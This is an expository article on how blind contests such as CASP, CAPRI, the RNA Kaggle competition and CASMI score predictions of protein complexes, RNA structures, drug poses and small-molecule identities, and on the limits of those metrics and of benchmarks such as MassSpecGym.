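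### Antibodies

Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, have been among the hardest proteins to position in a complex. The partners in most complexes have evolved together, so AlphaFold can search for matching mutations between them, as it does within a single protein. An antibody and its target generally have not evolved together, because an immune system can develop a new antibody within weeks.

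In 2022, five targets paired the same mouse protein with different nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Wallner's group produced acceptable or better models for four of the five, including three of high quality. Three more targets were antibodies attached to a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. Nobody produced an acceptable model for two of these, but nearly everyone did for the third, because the archive already held a structure with a matching binding site. The same was true of the one nanobody that nearly everyone placed correctly. An overall success rate for antibodies can therefore depend heavily on how many of the binding sites are already known.

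In the 2024 round, more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, especially the antibody complexes, and each group typically got only about a quarter of these difficult targets right. But a group called kozakovvajda succeeded on more than 60% of the antibody targets without using AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold3 as its main modelling program.

AlQuraishi's 2020 forecast that complexes had become an engineering problem was mostly right for ordinary complexes, since a version of AlphaFold2 brought a large improvement within two years. The evidence on antibodies is less clear. Somebody found a better method, but not by simply extending AlphaFold. If its success rate was close to 60%, it still failed on more than a third of a fairly small number of targets.

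### An average of 0.8 without a known ceiling

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report average contact scores of about 0.8 for complexes in 2024. CASP's contact score is stricter than fnat because it combines the share of true contacts recovered with the share of predicted contacts that are true. The AlphaFold2-Multimer model that recovered 78% of the true contacts would score about 0.76, because 26% of the contacts it predicted were false.

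Nobody has measured the highest score that predictions of complexes could realistically reach, so it is unclear whether 0.8 is close to it. That limit is probably well below 1, partly because a contact is defined by a strict distance cutoff. A pair of amino acids 4.9 Å apart in one crystal and 5.1 Å apart in another counts as a contact only in the first. If two experiments each found 100 contacts and had 85 in common, one would score 0.85 against the other, and an average prediction of 0.8 would be nearly as good as a second experiment. If they had 97 in common, predictions would still be much less accurate than a second experiment. The archive contains many complexes that experimenters have measured more than once, so researchers could estimate the limit from existing data.

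Even if the ceiling were 0.85, an average of 0.8 would not show that the problem was nearly solved. The average would also be 0.8 if 70% of the targets scored 0.95 and the rest scored 0.45. Such a mixture is more likely than uniformly good results, because the assessors found that more than 30% of targets were very difficult.

Flat scores for complexes would mean something different from the saturation of single-protein scores, because many predictions of complexes in 2024 were wrong by far more than experimental error could explain. Accounts differ on whether the scores are flat. CASP's announcement of the 2026 round, which the forum user boboviz (2026) posted online, said that the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau". The 2024 assessors saw "moderate overall improvement" in complexes, which they thought probably came from AlphaFold3 and from groups generating far more models to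 choose from.

### Withholding the subunit counts

Until 2024, organizers of the joint rounds made the task easier by telling participants how many copies of each protein a complex contained. A biologist studying a new protein may not know this number, called the stoichiometry. In 2024, CASP added a stage in which groups had to work without it. The assessors found "reasonable success" at predicting the counts, but groups still struggled with large assemblies and with complexes that differed from their templates.

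CASP extended the approach in 2026. By midseason, it had released 31 protein targets without subunit counts and 19 complexes with them. The 31 included single proteins, so participants did not know in advance whether one of these targets was a complex. CAPRI took part again through its Round 65, the seventh round held jointly with CASP.

毛 and 杨 report that the team from Nankai University and the Tianjin supercomputing centre ranked first for the accuracy of its subunit counts. It also ranked first for complexes overall and for immune complexes, both in the first stage and in the two stages combined. These too are ranks without scores, so the team may still have predicted many of the immune complexes incorrectly.

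### Why nobody could point to the top class and declare success

CAPRI's classes apply to individual models. They do not specify how many targets must reach the top class for the problem to count as solved, or whether to count a single group's models or the best from all groups. In 2022, the best first-choice model from dozens of groups was of high quality for 55% of the units. That is not far below the two-thirds of targets on which AlphaFold2 passed CASP's threshold in 2020, but AlphaFold2 did so alone. The failures were also more serious, because an incorrect model of a complex may put the partner on the wrong side of the protein, whereas most of AlphaFold2's low-scoring models still had roughly the right shape.

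CASP's organisers could limit their claim to "single, ordered, proteins". A similar restriction is harder to write for complexes, because CAPRI's organisers could not reliably tell which ones would be easy. In 2022 they labelled targets as easy or difficult based on the available templates, AlphaFold's own model and its confidence, and how much the proteins changed shape or intertwined. Only seven of 72 groups had an acceptable or better first model for the tobacco protein, which was labelled easy, while 43 of 73 succeeded on a bacterial surface protein labelled difficult. The organisers did find that swapped domains were the hardest kind of target, followed by antibodies, intertwined chains and nanobodies. Leaving those out would make a claim of success more plausible, but it would also exclude many of the complexes that matter for medicine.

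With reliable confidence estimates, a biologist could decide whether to trust a particular model without knowing whether predicting complexes in general is a solved problem. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for an interface into the probability that the model exceeds a chosen DockQ threshold. It fits a curve to past results, constrained so that a higher confidence score never gives a lower probability. However, a model can pass the DockQ threshold for high quality and still be less accurate than an experiment.

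## RNA structures and drug binding: claims of success put to blind tests

After AlphaFold2, researchers applied deep learning to molecules other than proteins and soon reported success. CASP's newer categories for RNA and drug-like molecules allowed blind tests of such reports. CASP's organisers reject claims that deep learning has solved RNA and DNA structures, but don't name anyone who made those claims.

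*E2Efold-3D* (2022) made a weaker claim than some other announcements. It described the first program to predict a structure directly from an RNA sequence by deep learning, and called the predictions accurate, which could mean anything from getting the overall shape right to placing every atom correctly.

### RNA in CASP16

RNA is a chain of nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases. Two stretches of the chain can wind into a double helix when their bases form standard pairs, called Watson-Crick pairs. Other bases pair through different edges, often where helices meet, and these non-standard pairs help hold the helices in their final arrangement. *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* explains that a model with roughly the right arrangement of helices can resemble the real molecule in outline but be too open and lack the contacts that hold the real one together.

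CASP's 2024 round (CASP16) had 42 targets containing RNA or DNA, and two teams assessed the predictions independently. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, scored 36 single molecules, all but one of them RNA. They relied mainly on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1/(1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the number of nucleotides in the reference and dᵢ is the distance between a nucleotide's predicted and measured positions, after a program superimposes the structures to maximize the score. A nucleotide that is off by d₀ earns half a point. For RNA, d₀ grows with the length of the chain, from about 3.5 Å for 100 nucleotides to 9.5 Å for 400. By convention, a score above 0.45 means the model has the right overall fold. This threshold is very lenient by the standards of protein prediction, since a 400-nucleotide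 model could reach it with every nucleotide 9.5 Å out of place.

At least one group reached the passing score for 21 of the 36 targets. Nearly half of the targets had no template, and only two of those were among the 21 successes. One was OLE RNA, a large molecule with many known relatives in other species. The relatives probably helped, as they do with proteins. Four other targets without templates, all from the ROOL family of RNAs, support this explanation. The best score was 0.376 for the one with the most known relatives and 0.284 for the one with the fewest, though both scores were too low to pass.

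Kretsch and colleagues also checked whether poor experimental data could explain the low scores. They looked for RNAs whose structures two independent groups had solved, and compared each pair of structures using TM-align, a version of the score that doesn't require nucleotides to match by their position in the sequence. When the resolution was between 2 and 5 Å, the pairs scored between 0.8 and 1.0. The assessors therefore proposed 0.8 as a reasonable goal for prediction. This threshold has a better basis than CASP's threshold of 90 for proteins, which came from the plateau of older methods. It is still lenient, because 0.8 was the score of the experimental pairs that agreed least.

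The assessors set aside the targets that already had a template scoring above 0.8. Among the rest, only three had any prediction that passed, and all three had fairly good templates and thousands of related sequences. For some of the RNAs that nobody predicted well, independent experiments agreed with each other to above 0.95, so errors in the reference structures cannot explain those failures.

The second team came from RNA-Puzzles, a contest that has tested RNA predictions since 2010. In *CASP16 RNA-Puzzles Assessments* (Westhof, Miao and Bu, 2024), the team put more weight on the network of contacts between bases. They found the accuracy acceptable but surprisingly variable when a template was available, and "poor and irregular" when there was none. They added that the targets had been very ambitious. Although the two teams used different measures, they reached much the same conclusion.

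Westhof and colleagues also warned that the overall fold can be deceptive. The groups predicted standard pairs well, even for RNAs without templates, but not non-standard pairs. Even the best groups averaged below 0.5 on non-standard pairs, on a scale like that of CASP's contact score for protein complexes. One target, R1205, is a piece of viral RNA that resists digestion by an enzyme. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the closest model got nearly all of its standard pairs right, but missed all six non-standard pairs and added a false one. Kretsch and colleagues identify three bases, held together by non-standard pairs, as the part that evolution has conserved and that matters for the molecule's function. No group predicted all three bases together.

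Complexes were even harder to predict. Eleven targets consisted of several copies of the same RNA, and the groups accurately predicted the contacts between copies for only one, which had an excellent template. In *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, the experimenters who had supplied the structures examined the models and also concluded that prediction for RNA and DNA lags far behind that for proteins.

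Deep learning did help when researchers combined it with other methods. Vfold, the most accurate group, used AlphaFold3 alongside a traditional physics-based method. On its own, the AlphaFold3 server finished behind 12 other groups on single molecules. To compare CASP16 with earlier blind tests, Kretsch and colleagues subtracted the score of the best available template from that of the best prediction. The average gain had risen from 0.027 to 0.060, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The improvement was clearer for automatic servers. Before 2024, their best predictions were on average worse than the best template, but in 2024 they were slightly better.

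### Testing programs instead of predictions

In February 2025, several of the same researchers started a contest on Kaggle, an online platform for machine-learning competitions. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,700 teams took part. The teams submitted programs instead of predictions, and Kaggle ran them on its own computers, without internet access, on RNA sequences the teams could not see. For each sequence, a program had to produce five structural models giving the position of one atom per nucleotide, and the best of the five counted.

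During the first phase, which ended in late May, a public leaderboard showed each program's average score on hidden targets. Teams could submit twice a day and use the scores to improve their programs. The final ranking depended on 20 other targets, whose structures became public only after the teams had chosen their final programs. Ten of these were also RNA-Puzzles targets, so the organisers could compare the programs with Vfold's human experts.

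| Average TM-align score | Public leaderboard | Ten later targets shared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Program by team "john" | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| Program by team "odat" | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Program by team "Eigen" | 0.615 | 0.425 |
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.461 | 0.507 |

The best program was 0.21 ahead of the experts on the public leaderboard and slightly behind them on the later targets. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the public lead. The leaderboard gave the teams indirect information about the answers, and for the targets reused from CASP16, the teams had nearly a year of additional data that Vfold lacked. On the later targets, the differences between Vfold and the three programs were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, but with only ten targets, a substantial difference could have gone undetected.

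An out-of-date database also handicapped the experts, causing Vfold to miss suitable templates for two of the ten targets. On one of these it scored 0.373, while some Kaggle programs found the template and scored above 0.8. If Vfold had scored 0.8 on that target, its average would have risen to about 0.55. The programs searched the archive better, but scoring nearly as well as the experts is weak evidence that they can work out an unfamiliar fold.

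The two best programs relied on templates. The winner, john, used deep learning for some targets but would have scored slightly higher with only its template method, which used none. Relying on templates was possible because 19 of the 20 final targets had a potential template, compared with 56% of RNA targets in CASP16 and 25% in CASP15. Some of the large RNAs that nobody could predict well in 2024 became easier to predict once experimenters had published the structures of related RNAs. Average scores can therefore rise because the archive of known structures has grown, even if nobody has become better at predicting a new fold.

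When teams submit programs instead of predictions, any structure published after the programs are fixed can serve as a blind target, and the experimenter does not have to keep it secret. Ten of the final Kaggle targets were such structures. They were easier than the RNA-Puzzles targets, which suggests that contests can understate performance on the structures experimenters ordinarily publish. Running a fixed program also removes any doubt about how much a human expert contributed. But it excludes methods that need an expert, and a leaderboard lets teams tune their programs to a small set of targets, which CASP does not.

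The contest also could not test non-standard base pairs, which groups had found hardest in 2024, because a model with one atom per nucleotide doesn't show which edges of the bases are touching. After the contest, the organisers combined several teams' ideas in a program called RNAPro, which averaged 0.640 on the 20 final targets, higher than any original entry. They had already seen the results for those targets, and say that RNAPro needs a new blind test.

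By June 2026, 103 groups had submitted RNA predictions to CASP's next round, which was the first to ask groups to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA models. *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era* (Miao and Westhof, 2026), a set of slides by the organisers of RNA-Puzzles, still listed non-standard base pairs, the overall arrangement of helices, and physically implausible features such as knots and clashes among the things recent programs get wrong.

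### What a 2 Å pass mark allows

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a particular protein. Chemists call the bound molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the protein its pose. Researchers usually count a predicted pose as correct if its RMSD is below 2 or 2.5 Å. To calculate the RMSD, a program superimposes the predicted and measured binding sites, then compares the positions of the ligand's non-hydrogen atoms.

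Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, say the field chose this range because drug design needs predictions of that quality. The pass mark is therefore based on what a task requires, like the 1.5 Å rule for molecular replacement, but Gilson and colleagues don't show how quickly a pose loses its value as the error grows. The practical basis for this convention is also disputed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would be happy with 2.5 Å, and consider 1 Å more realistic.

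Because RMSD is a kind of average, a pose can score well despite an important mistake. Suppose a ligand has 25 atoms and a program places 21 of them perfectly but puts the other four on the wrong side, 5 Å from where they belong. The RMSD is √(4 × 5² / 25) = 2 Å. If those four atoms form the bond that holds the drug in place, the pose just meets the 2 Å limit even though it lacks the contact that explains why the drug works.

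RMSD also measures only how far each atom is from its correct position, not whether the resulting arrangement is physically possible. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If a program moves each of them 0.7 Å towards the other, they end up an impossible 0.1 Å apart, but neither error is large enough to fail the pose. A ligand 2 Å too close to the wall of its pocket may also overlap with the protein's atoms and still pass.

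CASP's assessors also used LDDT-PLI, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between ligand atoms and nearby protein atoms, and penalises predicted contacts that are absent from the crystal structure. Gilson and colleagues show two poses that both have an RMSD of 2.5 Å but have LDDT-PLI scores of 0.83 and 0.68. The two measures ranked the groups similarly, so the choice between them hardly affects who wins, but it matters more to a chemist who needs to know whether a particular pose has the right contacts.

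### AlphaFold3 and classical docking

For CASP16, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied unpublished structures from their own projects, and an academic consortium added one more. This gave 229 poses to predict, but 189 were for a single enzyme, autotaxin. The rest were 20 for Mpro, an enzyme of the virus that causes Covid-19, 17 for chymase, two for cathepsin G and one for a protein called WDR55. The assessors had planned to use 25 Mpro structures, but found after the contest that five had been public well before the deadline, and excluded them.

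The assessors ran AlphaFold3 after the round, because its public version could not yet handle arbitrary ligands while the contest was open. They also ran Boltz-1, a similar program, and AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program. None of these runs was blind, but the assessors confirmed that the deep-learning programs had not been trained on data unavailable to the contestants. The table gives average LDDT-PLI scores and includes ClusPro, the best contest entry. The last column weights each protein equally.

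| Method | All poses | Chymase | Cathepsin G | Autotaxin | Mpro | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| ClusPro | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Boltz-1 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AutoDock Vina | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

AlphaFold3 comes first either way, but autotaxin exaggerates its lead over the other programs. ClusPro did better than AlphaFold3 on Mpro partly because of how the assessors scored missing predictions. They had no AlphaFold3 predictions for the four ligands, out of 20, that bind chemically to the protein, so they gave it a zero for each. AlphaFold3's average on the other 16 would be about 0.79.

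The comparison with Vina also overstates AlphaFold3's lead over the best older methods. The assessors ran Vina with standard settings and one fixed shape for each protein, and they expect that tuning would have improved its results. ClusPro, like the other leading entries, started from known structures of similar complexes. AlphaFold3's lead of 0.11 over ClusPro is therefore a fairer measure of progress than its lead of 0.42 over Vina. The smaller lead is also impressive because AlphaFold3 ran without expert help.

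Despite these scores, AlphaFold3's poses are not equivalent to experimental ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a median RMSD of just over 1 Å, so about half of the poses would satisfy a chemist who needs 1 Å accuracy. A substantial number were much worse and pulled the average up to nearly 2 Å. For most of these failures, at least one contestant had submitted a better pose. Across the whole contest, at least one group scored above 0.6 on 98% of the targets, while the average group did so on 17%. A chemist would therefore still need to know which method to trust. AlphaFold3's confidence scores gave some guidance, as their rank correlation with accuracy was 0.53. Most contestants' own estimates were less informative.

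### Binding strength

A correct pose shows where a molecule binds but not how strongly, and drug designers need to know both. Gilson and colleagues compared predictions of binding strength with a laboratory measure called IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves an enzyme's activity. They scored only the ranking, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

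Random guessing gives a τ of about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After the assessors removed 18 measurements that turned out to be public already, the best group scored 0.39, which means it put about 70% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

The highest τ that predictions can be expected to reach is below 1, because measurement errors change the order of similar compounds. To estimate this limit, the assessors assumed that a measured IC50 is typically off by a factor of about three. They added random errors of this size to the data 1,000 times and compared each altered ranking with the original. The average τ was 0.73, or about 87% of pairs in the right order, and the best predictions scored well below that.

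The factor of three is a common estimate of laboratory error and was not measured by repeating these experiments. If one company's laboratory measures its own compounds more consistently than that, the ceiling is higher and the predictions are further below it. Larger errors would narrow the gap, but the assessors had to assume errors of about thirtyfold before the ceiling for autotaxin fell to roughly the level of the best predictions.

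The ceiling also depends on how much the compounds in the test differ in strength. The strongest and weakest autotaxin compounds differed by a factor of 8,700, and the ceiling was 0.76. For chymase the range was only 400-fold, so errors changed the order more often and the ceiling was 0.54. Some groups came close to this lower ceiling, but Gilson and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the chymase predictions more successful, because a test with such similar compounds is less able to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

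Ranking the compounds by molecular weight, on the assumption that heavier ones bind more strongly, predicted binding strength almost as well as the best group did. In a second stage, the organisers gave participants the measured structures of the complexes, but the predictions did not improve, so inaccurate poses were probably not the main obstacle. The results were no better than those of an earlier series of blind contests between 2016 and 2019, in which the best τ averaged 0.48. None of the groups used the slow simulations that had done well in the last of those contests, so the comparison doesn't cover every available method.

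### Similarity to the training data

Abriata and Dal Peraro call CASP16 the most serious test of its kind at CASP, but note that it covered only a handful of proteins. Although the drug-company structures were new, the archive already held structures of the main proteins with other ligands attached, and in many cases fragments resembling the new compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a recent benchmarking study that found the performance of such methods "degrades dramatically for novel complexes".

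CASP16 did not show that decline. Gilson and colleagues measured how closely each target resembled structures that were available when the programs were trained. Their score multiplies the similarity of the two ligands, in shape and chemical features, by the share of the binding site that the two proteins have in common. AlphaFold3's accuracy did not correlate with this score. But all the targets except WDR55 scored between 0.3 and 0.9, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about targets below 0.3, where the decline would matter most.

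WDR55 scored zero, and AlphaFold3 placed its ligand within 0.48 Å of the measured position. This shows that AlphaFold3 can succeed on an unfamiliar target, but a method that fails on three out of four such targets would still have a 25% chance of getting any given one right.

The proportion of familiar targets in a test can strongly affect a program's overall success rate. Suppose a program succeeds on 90% of targets that resemble its training data and on 10% of those that don't. If 95% of the targets are familiar, as in the Kaggle final, it succeeds on 86% overall. If half are familiar, it succeeds on 50%. In either case, a biologist whose molecule is unlike the training data has a 10% chance of getting a successful prediction.

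Testing a program only on structures published after its training data were collected stops it from memorising the answers, but this problem remains because new structures often resemble old ones. The Kaggle contest's organisers deliberately included three final targets with nearly identical relatives in the archive, as easy controls. Miao and Westhof want assessors to check for such overlap before and after each test, and to report familiar and unfamiliar targets separately. Westhof and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that this distinction is hard to make for AI methods, which can use what they have learned from a known structure without explicitly copying it.

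Nearly half of the RNA targets in CASP16 had no template, and the participating groups failed on almost all of those, which refuted the claim that RNA structure prediction was solved. The contest could not have tested a similar claim about drug binding in this way, because only one of its 229 drug-binding targets was unfamiliar.

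## CASMI: identifying small molecules from mass spectra

CASMI participants get measurements of a small molecule, such as a drug, a pesticide or a product of metabolism, and have to identify it. In CASP and CAPRI, participants already know the molecules and predict their structure. Each CASMI answer is either right or wrong, so the organisers did not need to set a distance that counted as close enough, but they still had to decide how to score a ranked list of guesses. They also changed the task from round to round.

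### How a mass spectrometer breaks up a molecule

The chemist passes the sample through a column that slows different molecules by different amounts. The time a molecule takes to come out is its retention time. A fine spray then gives the molecule an electric charge, usually by adding or removing a hydrogen nucleus. The instrument measures the mass of the charged molecule, isolates molecules of that mass and makes them collide with a gas until they break. It records the mass and abundance of each charged fragment in a list called the spectrum.

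The mass of the intact molecule limits which chemical formulas are possible, but many molecules can share a formula. These isomers contain the same atoms in different arrangements and have the same mass, so the chemist needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the fragments or the retention time. *A Metabolomics Workflow for Analyzing Complex Biological Samples* gives the example of pipecolic acid, a small amino acid. A database search for its mass returned 219 compounds, and the fragments narrowed these to four: the two mirror-image forms of pipecolic acid and two other molecules.

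Fragments often fit several possible molecules because related molecules tend to break at the same weak bonds, and some rearrange as they break. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, describe a drug to which the body has added an oxygen atom. The molecule often loses water when it breaks if the oxygen is in an OH group on a carbon chain, but usually doesn't if the OH group is on an aromatic ring. The spectrum can therefore show whether the oxygen is on the chain or the ring, but it often doesn't show the oxygen's position on the ring, and then no program can determine that position from the fragments.

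### What chemists accept as identification

CASMI co-founder Emma Schymanski and her colleagues proposed a five-level scale for reporting how firmly a chemist has identified a molecule. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants* calls it the most widely adopted framework.

| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A pure sample, measured in the same way, matches |
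| 2 | Probable structure | A clear match to a library spectrum (2a), or other evidence that rules out every alternative (2b) |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | Evidence for a class of molecule or several possible structures |
| 4 | Formula | Evidence that allows only one formula |
| 5 | Mass of interest | An exact mass |

To reach Level 1, a chemist has to obtain the pure compound, called a reference standard, run it on the same instrument and check that its retention time and fragments match those of the unknown. A prediction from a spectrum can suggest which standard to buy, but it can't replace this measurement, even if it is correct and ranks first among a thousand candidates. A high score isn't enough for Level 2b either, because it doesn't rule out the other structures that fit the data.

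For many compounds nobody sells a standard, so Level 2 is often the best a chemist can do. Even a Level 1 identification can be incomplete. A standard of pipecolic acid would rule out the two other molecules but, with this method, would not show which mirror-image form was in the sample.

The scale distinguishes a correct identification from one that has been shown to be correct. CASMI can test whether predictions are correct because its organisers generally know what they put into the instrument. In 2016, for example, they measured mixtures of pure standards. Errors in the reference answers are therefore a much smaller problem than in CASP, where experimenters have to infer the structure. They can still occur, and in 2022 the organisers excluded four challenges because they had given participants a wrong mass or file. Public collections of spectra are less dependable. Gupta, Qiang and colleagues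 (2026) report in *Comprehensive Curation and Harmonization of Small-Molecule MS/MS Libraries in Spectraverse* that these collections contain poor spectra and labels that make no chemical sense.

### How CASMI scores a ranked list

Entrants in the early rounds submitted a scored list of candidate molecules for each challenge. Whoever ranked the true molecule highest won the challenge, and whoever won the most challenges won the category. An entrant could therefore win without identifying the molecule. Schymanski and Neumann report that in 2012 one team won a challenge with the true molecule in 11th place, because the only other participant to list it had placed it 25th.

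Ties complicate the ranking. Suppose two wrong candidates score higher than the true molecule and three more have the same score as it does. In 2012, the organisers used the worst possible rank:

Rank = candidates with a better score + candidates with an equal score

The second number includes the true molecule, so its rank here is 2 + 4 = 6. Participants pointed out that they could do better by adding tiny random numbers to their scores, which would break the tie and put the true molecule anywhere from third to sixth. In 2016, the organisers switched to the average of the tied positions, which is 4.5 here.

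That removed the advantage in the average rank but not in the number of wins. If an entrant's true molecule ties with one other for first place, its rank is 1.5, and the entrant loses to anyone who ranks it first. An entrant who breaks the tie at random will rank it first half the time. This matters for programs that often give equal scores. One entry in 2016 averaged 1,098 candidates per challenge but only 616 different scores.

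The organisers' list of candidates also affects the result. In 2012 entrants found their own candidates, and those who searched small databases often missed the true molecule. In 2016 the organisers supplied a list for each challenge, with an average of about 1,100 candidates after removing duplicates, and made sure that the true molecule was on it. This let them compare how well programs rank candidates. A chemist with a real unknown can't be sure that the list includes the true molecule, and if it doesn't, every program will rank a wrong one first.

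CASMI compares only two-dimensional structures, meaning which atoms are bonded to which, so both mirror-image forms of pipecolic acid would count as correct. This is fair because their spectra are usually indistinguishable, but it makes the task easier than naming the exact molecule. On a later benchmark, one program's success rate fell from 9.05% to 4.97% when its answers also had to match in three dimensions.

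### From 14 challenges to 500

The first round, in 2012, had 14 challenges of the kind described here and four outside entrants, three of whom tried to identify structures. Herbert Oberacher won that category by searching libraries of measured spectra. He entered only five challenges and got three right, each time with a single suggestion. For six of the 14 challenges, no outside entrant found the true structure. The round had too few entrants and challenges to show much about how well the field could identify molecules.

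*Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016* (Schymanski, Ruttkies and colleagues, 2017) describes that year's 208 challenges for automatic methods. One category allowed only programs that work from the fragments. Céline Brouard's team came first in it by winning 86 challenges (41%), but ranked the true molecule first in only 62 (30%). In the other 24 challenges it won, at least one wrong molecule scored as high as the true one or higher.

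Kai Dührkop's team came second with 82 wins, although it had ranked more true molecules first (70) than the winner and had entered only 127 of the 208 challenges. A team's number of wins also depends on who else takes part. After the contest, the organisers scored additional versions of the programs alongside the original entries. Brouard's wins fell to 73 and Dührkop's to 74, which reversed their order even though their predictions had not changed.

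The second category allowed any additional information. Tobias Kind's team won it with 159 wins (76%) and ranked the true molecule first in 146 cases (70%). The runner-up had almost as many wins, 156, but ranked the true molecule first in only 120 cases.

The University of Jena's *CASMI 2017 results are out* reports that Dührkop's program correctly identified 66 of 198 compounds (33%) in the category for ranking candidates automatically. This figure counts correct identifications, so it is comparable to the 30% or 34% of 2016, not the 41%. The organisers did not supply isotope patterns, the small extra signals from heavier versions of the same atoms, which help to determine the formula. Without them, the program often chose a wrong formula and discarded the true structure.

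The Fiehn Lab at the University of California, Davis, organised the 2022 round, which had 250 priority challenges and 250 optional ones, for a total of 500 unknowns. Participants got raw instrument data and had to extract the spectra themselves or ask for them. The lab's *CASMI FAQ* explains that there was no candidate list and that only each entrant's best answer counted.

Dührkop's results on the priority challenges show that the structure was the hardest part to identify. He got the formula right in 94% of his attempts and the class of molecule in 69%, but the structure in only 26%. In the Fiehn Lab's table, the highest success rate for structures is 38%, from an entry that attempted only 55 priority challenges and got 21 right. Out of all 249 valid priority challenges, that entry got 8% right, and the best result was 23%, from two groups with 58 correct structures each.

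Dührkop's entries are the closest CASMI has to a continuous record, although he changed the program between rounds. The table shows the share of the challenges he attempted in which his first answer was correct.

| Round | Conditions | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, as entered | Candidate list supplied | 70 of 127 | 55% |
| 2016, retrained without the challenge molecules | Candidate list supplied | 36 of 127 | 28% |
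| 2017 | No isotope patterns | 66 of 198 | 33% |
| 2022 | No candidate list; compounds absent from public spectral libraries | 121 of 441 | 27% |

The second row suggests that the program's accuracy halved between the first and last rows, six years apart, because its training data had included some of the 2016 challenge molecules. Before the 2016 answers came out, Dührkop's team noticed that for 67 challenges the program's top candidate was in the training data. After the contest, the team removed all the challenge molecules from the training data and ran the program again, and the number of first places fell from 70 to 36. On molecules it had not been trained on, the program did about as well in 2016 with a list to choose from as it did in 2022 without one. This hints at progress, but the two sets of molecules may have differed in difficulty.

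Other entrants had also trained their programs on some of the challenge molecules. Only 87 of the challenges in CASMI 2016 involved molecules that were in no entrant's training data, and the best program ranked the correct molecule first in 16 of them (18%).

### Ranking molecules by how famous they are

The gap between 41% and 76% in 2016 came mostly from what chemists call metadata, which is information about the candidates, such as the number of papers that mention each molecule. Suppose a program gives four candidates the fragmentation scores below, and an entrant adds to each score the candidate's paper count divided by the highest count on the list.

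| Candidate | Fragmentation score | Papers | Papers ÷ 400 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.87 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.83 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.78 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.78 |

If the unknown is D, a common pesticide, the paper count moves it from fourth place to first. But if the unknown is A, a recently discovered breakdown product of another chemical, it already ranked first on its fragments, and the paper count moves it down to second. The chemist would then report D, which isn't in the sample.

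In 2016 this kind of help made a large difference. When the organisers ranked the candidates by number of references alone, without using the spectra, the true molecule came first in 143 of the 208 challenges, compared with 146 for Kind's winning entry. Choosing the candidate with the lowest identification number in the database ChemSpider was right 113 times, because familiar substances tend to have been added early. A combination of six fragmentation programs was right 82 times, and adding references and retention times raised this to 164. Most of the success in the second category could therefore have come from favouring well-known molecules.

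There is still a good case for allowing metadata. A common pesticide is more likely to turn up in river water than an obscure isomer, and a chemist who ignored this would make more mistakes. One of the 2016 teams remarked that no chemist would use such software without a database or spectral library. On ten challenges that were also open to people working by hand, programs that used metadata achieved ranks similar to the human entrants', while programs that used only the spectra generally did worse.

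The argument against using metadata is that the contest is supposed to show how well programs interpret spectra. Schymanski and colleagues acknowledge that metadata is misleading for that purpose and that it cannot help with molecules nobody has described. The value of metadata also depends on which compounds the organisers pick. In 2016 they picked mostly well-known man-made substances, and the same strategy would have done poorly in a round of new breakdown products.

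Holding two separate categories was a sensible compromise. But the 76% is hard to interpret without the result for references alone, which the organisers calculated only after the contest.

### MassSpecGym and its shortcuts

CASMI has had only six rounds since 2012, and none since 2022. Researchers who want to test a new program now mostly use MassSpecGym, a public benchmark released in 2024. Its answers are public, so it isn't a blind contest. Its designers instead split the molecules so that none in the test set closely resembles one in the training set.

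In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) checked 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark and found problems in at least 18. Several of the problems affected a task in which a program is given the formula and must pick the true molecule from a list of up to 256. The researchers tested how well a program could do this task without the spectrum.

| Method | Uses the spectrum | True molecule ranked first |
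|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 3% |
| MIST, trained with extra simulated spectra | Yes | 40% |
| GLACIER | Yes | 39% |
| Order in which the database PubChem returns the candidates | No | 50% |
| Classifier that looks at how the structures are written | No | 99.7% |
| Same classifier, after a correction to the benchmark | No | 8% |

The classifier succeeded because the benchmark's designers had written the true molecules in a different text format from the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues fixed this by writing all the molecules in the same format. The PubChem result is harder to fix, and a trivial rule that ignores the spectrum still beats the best programs that use it. The result resembles the success of low ChemSpider numbers in 2016, because chemists tend to have measured spectra for common molecules, while the wrong candidates come from a database full of rarer ones.

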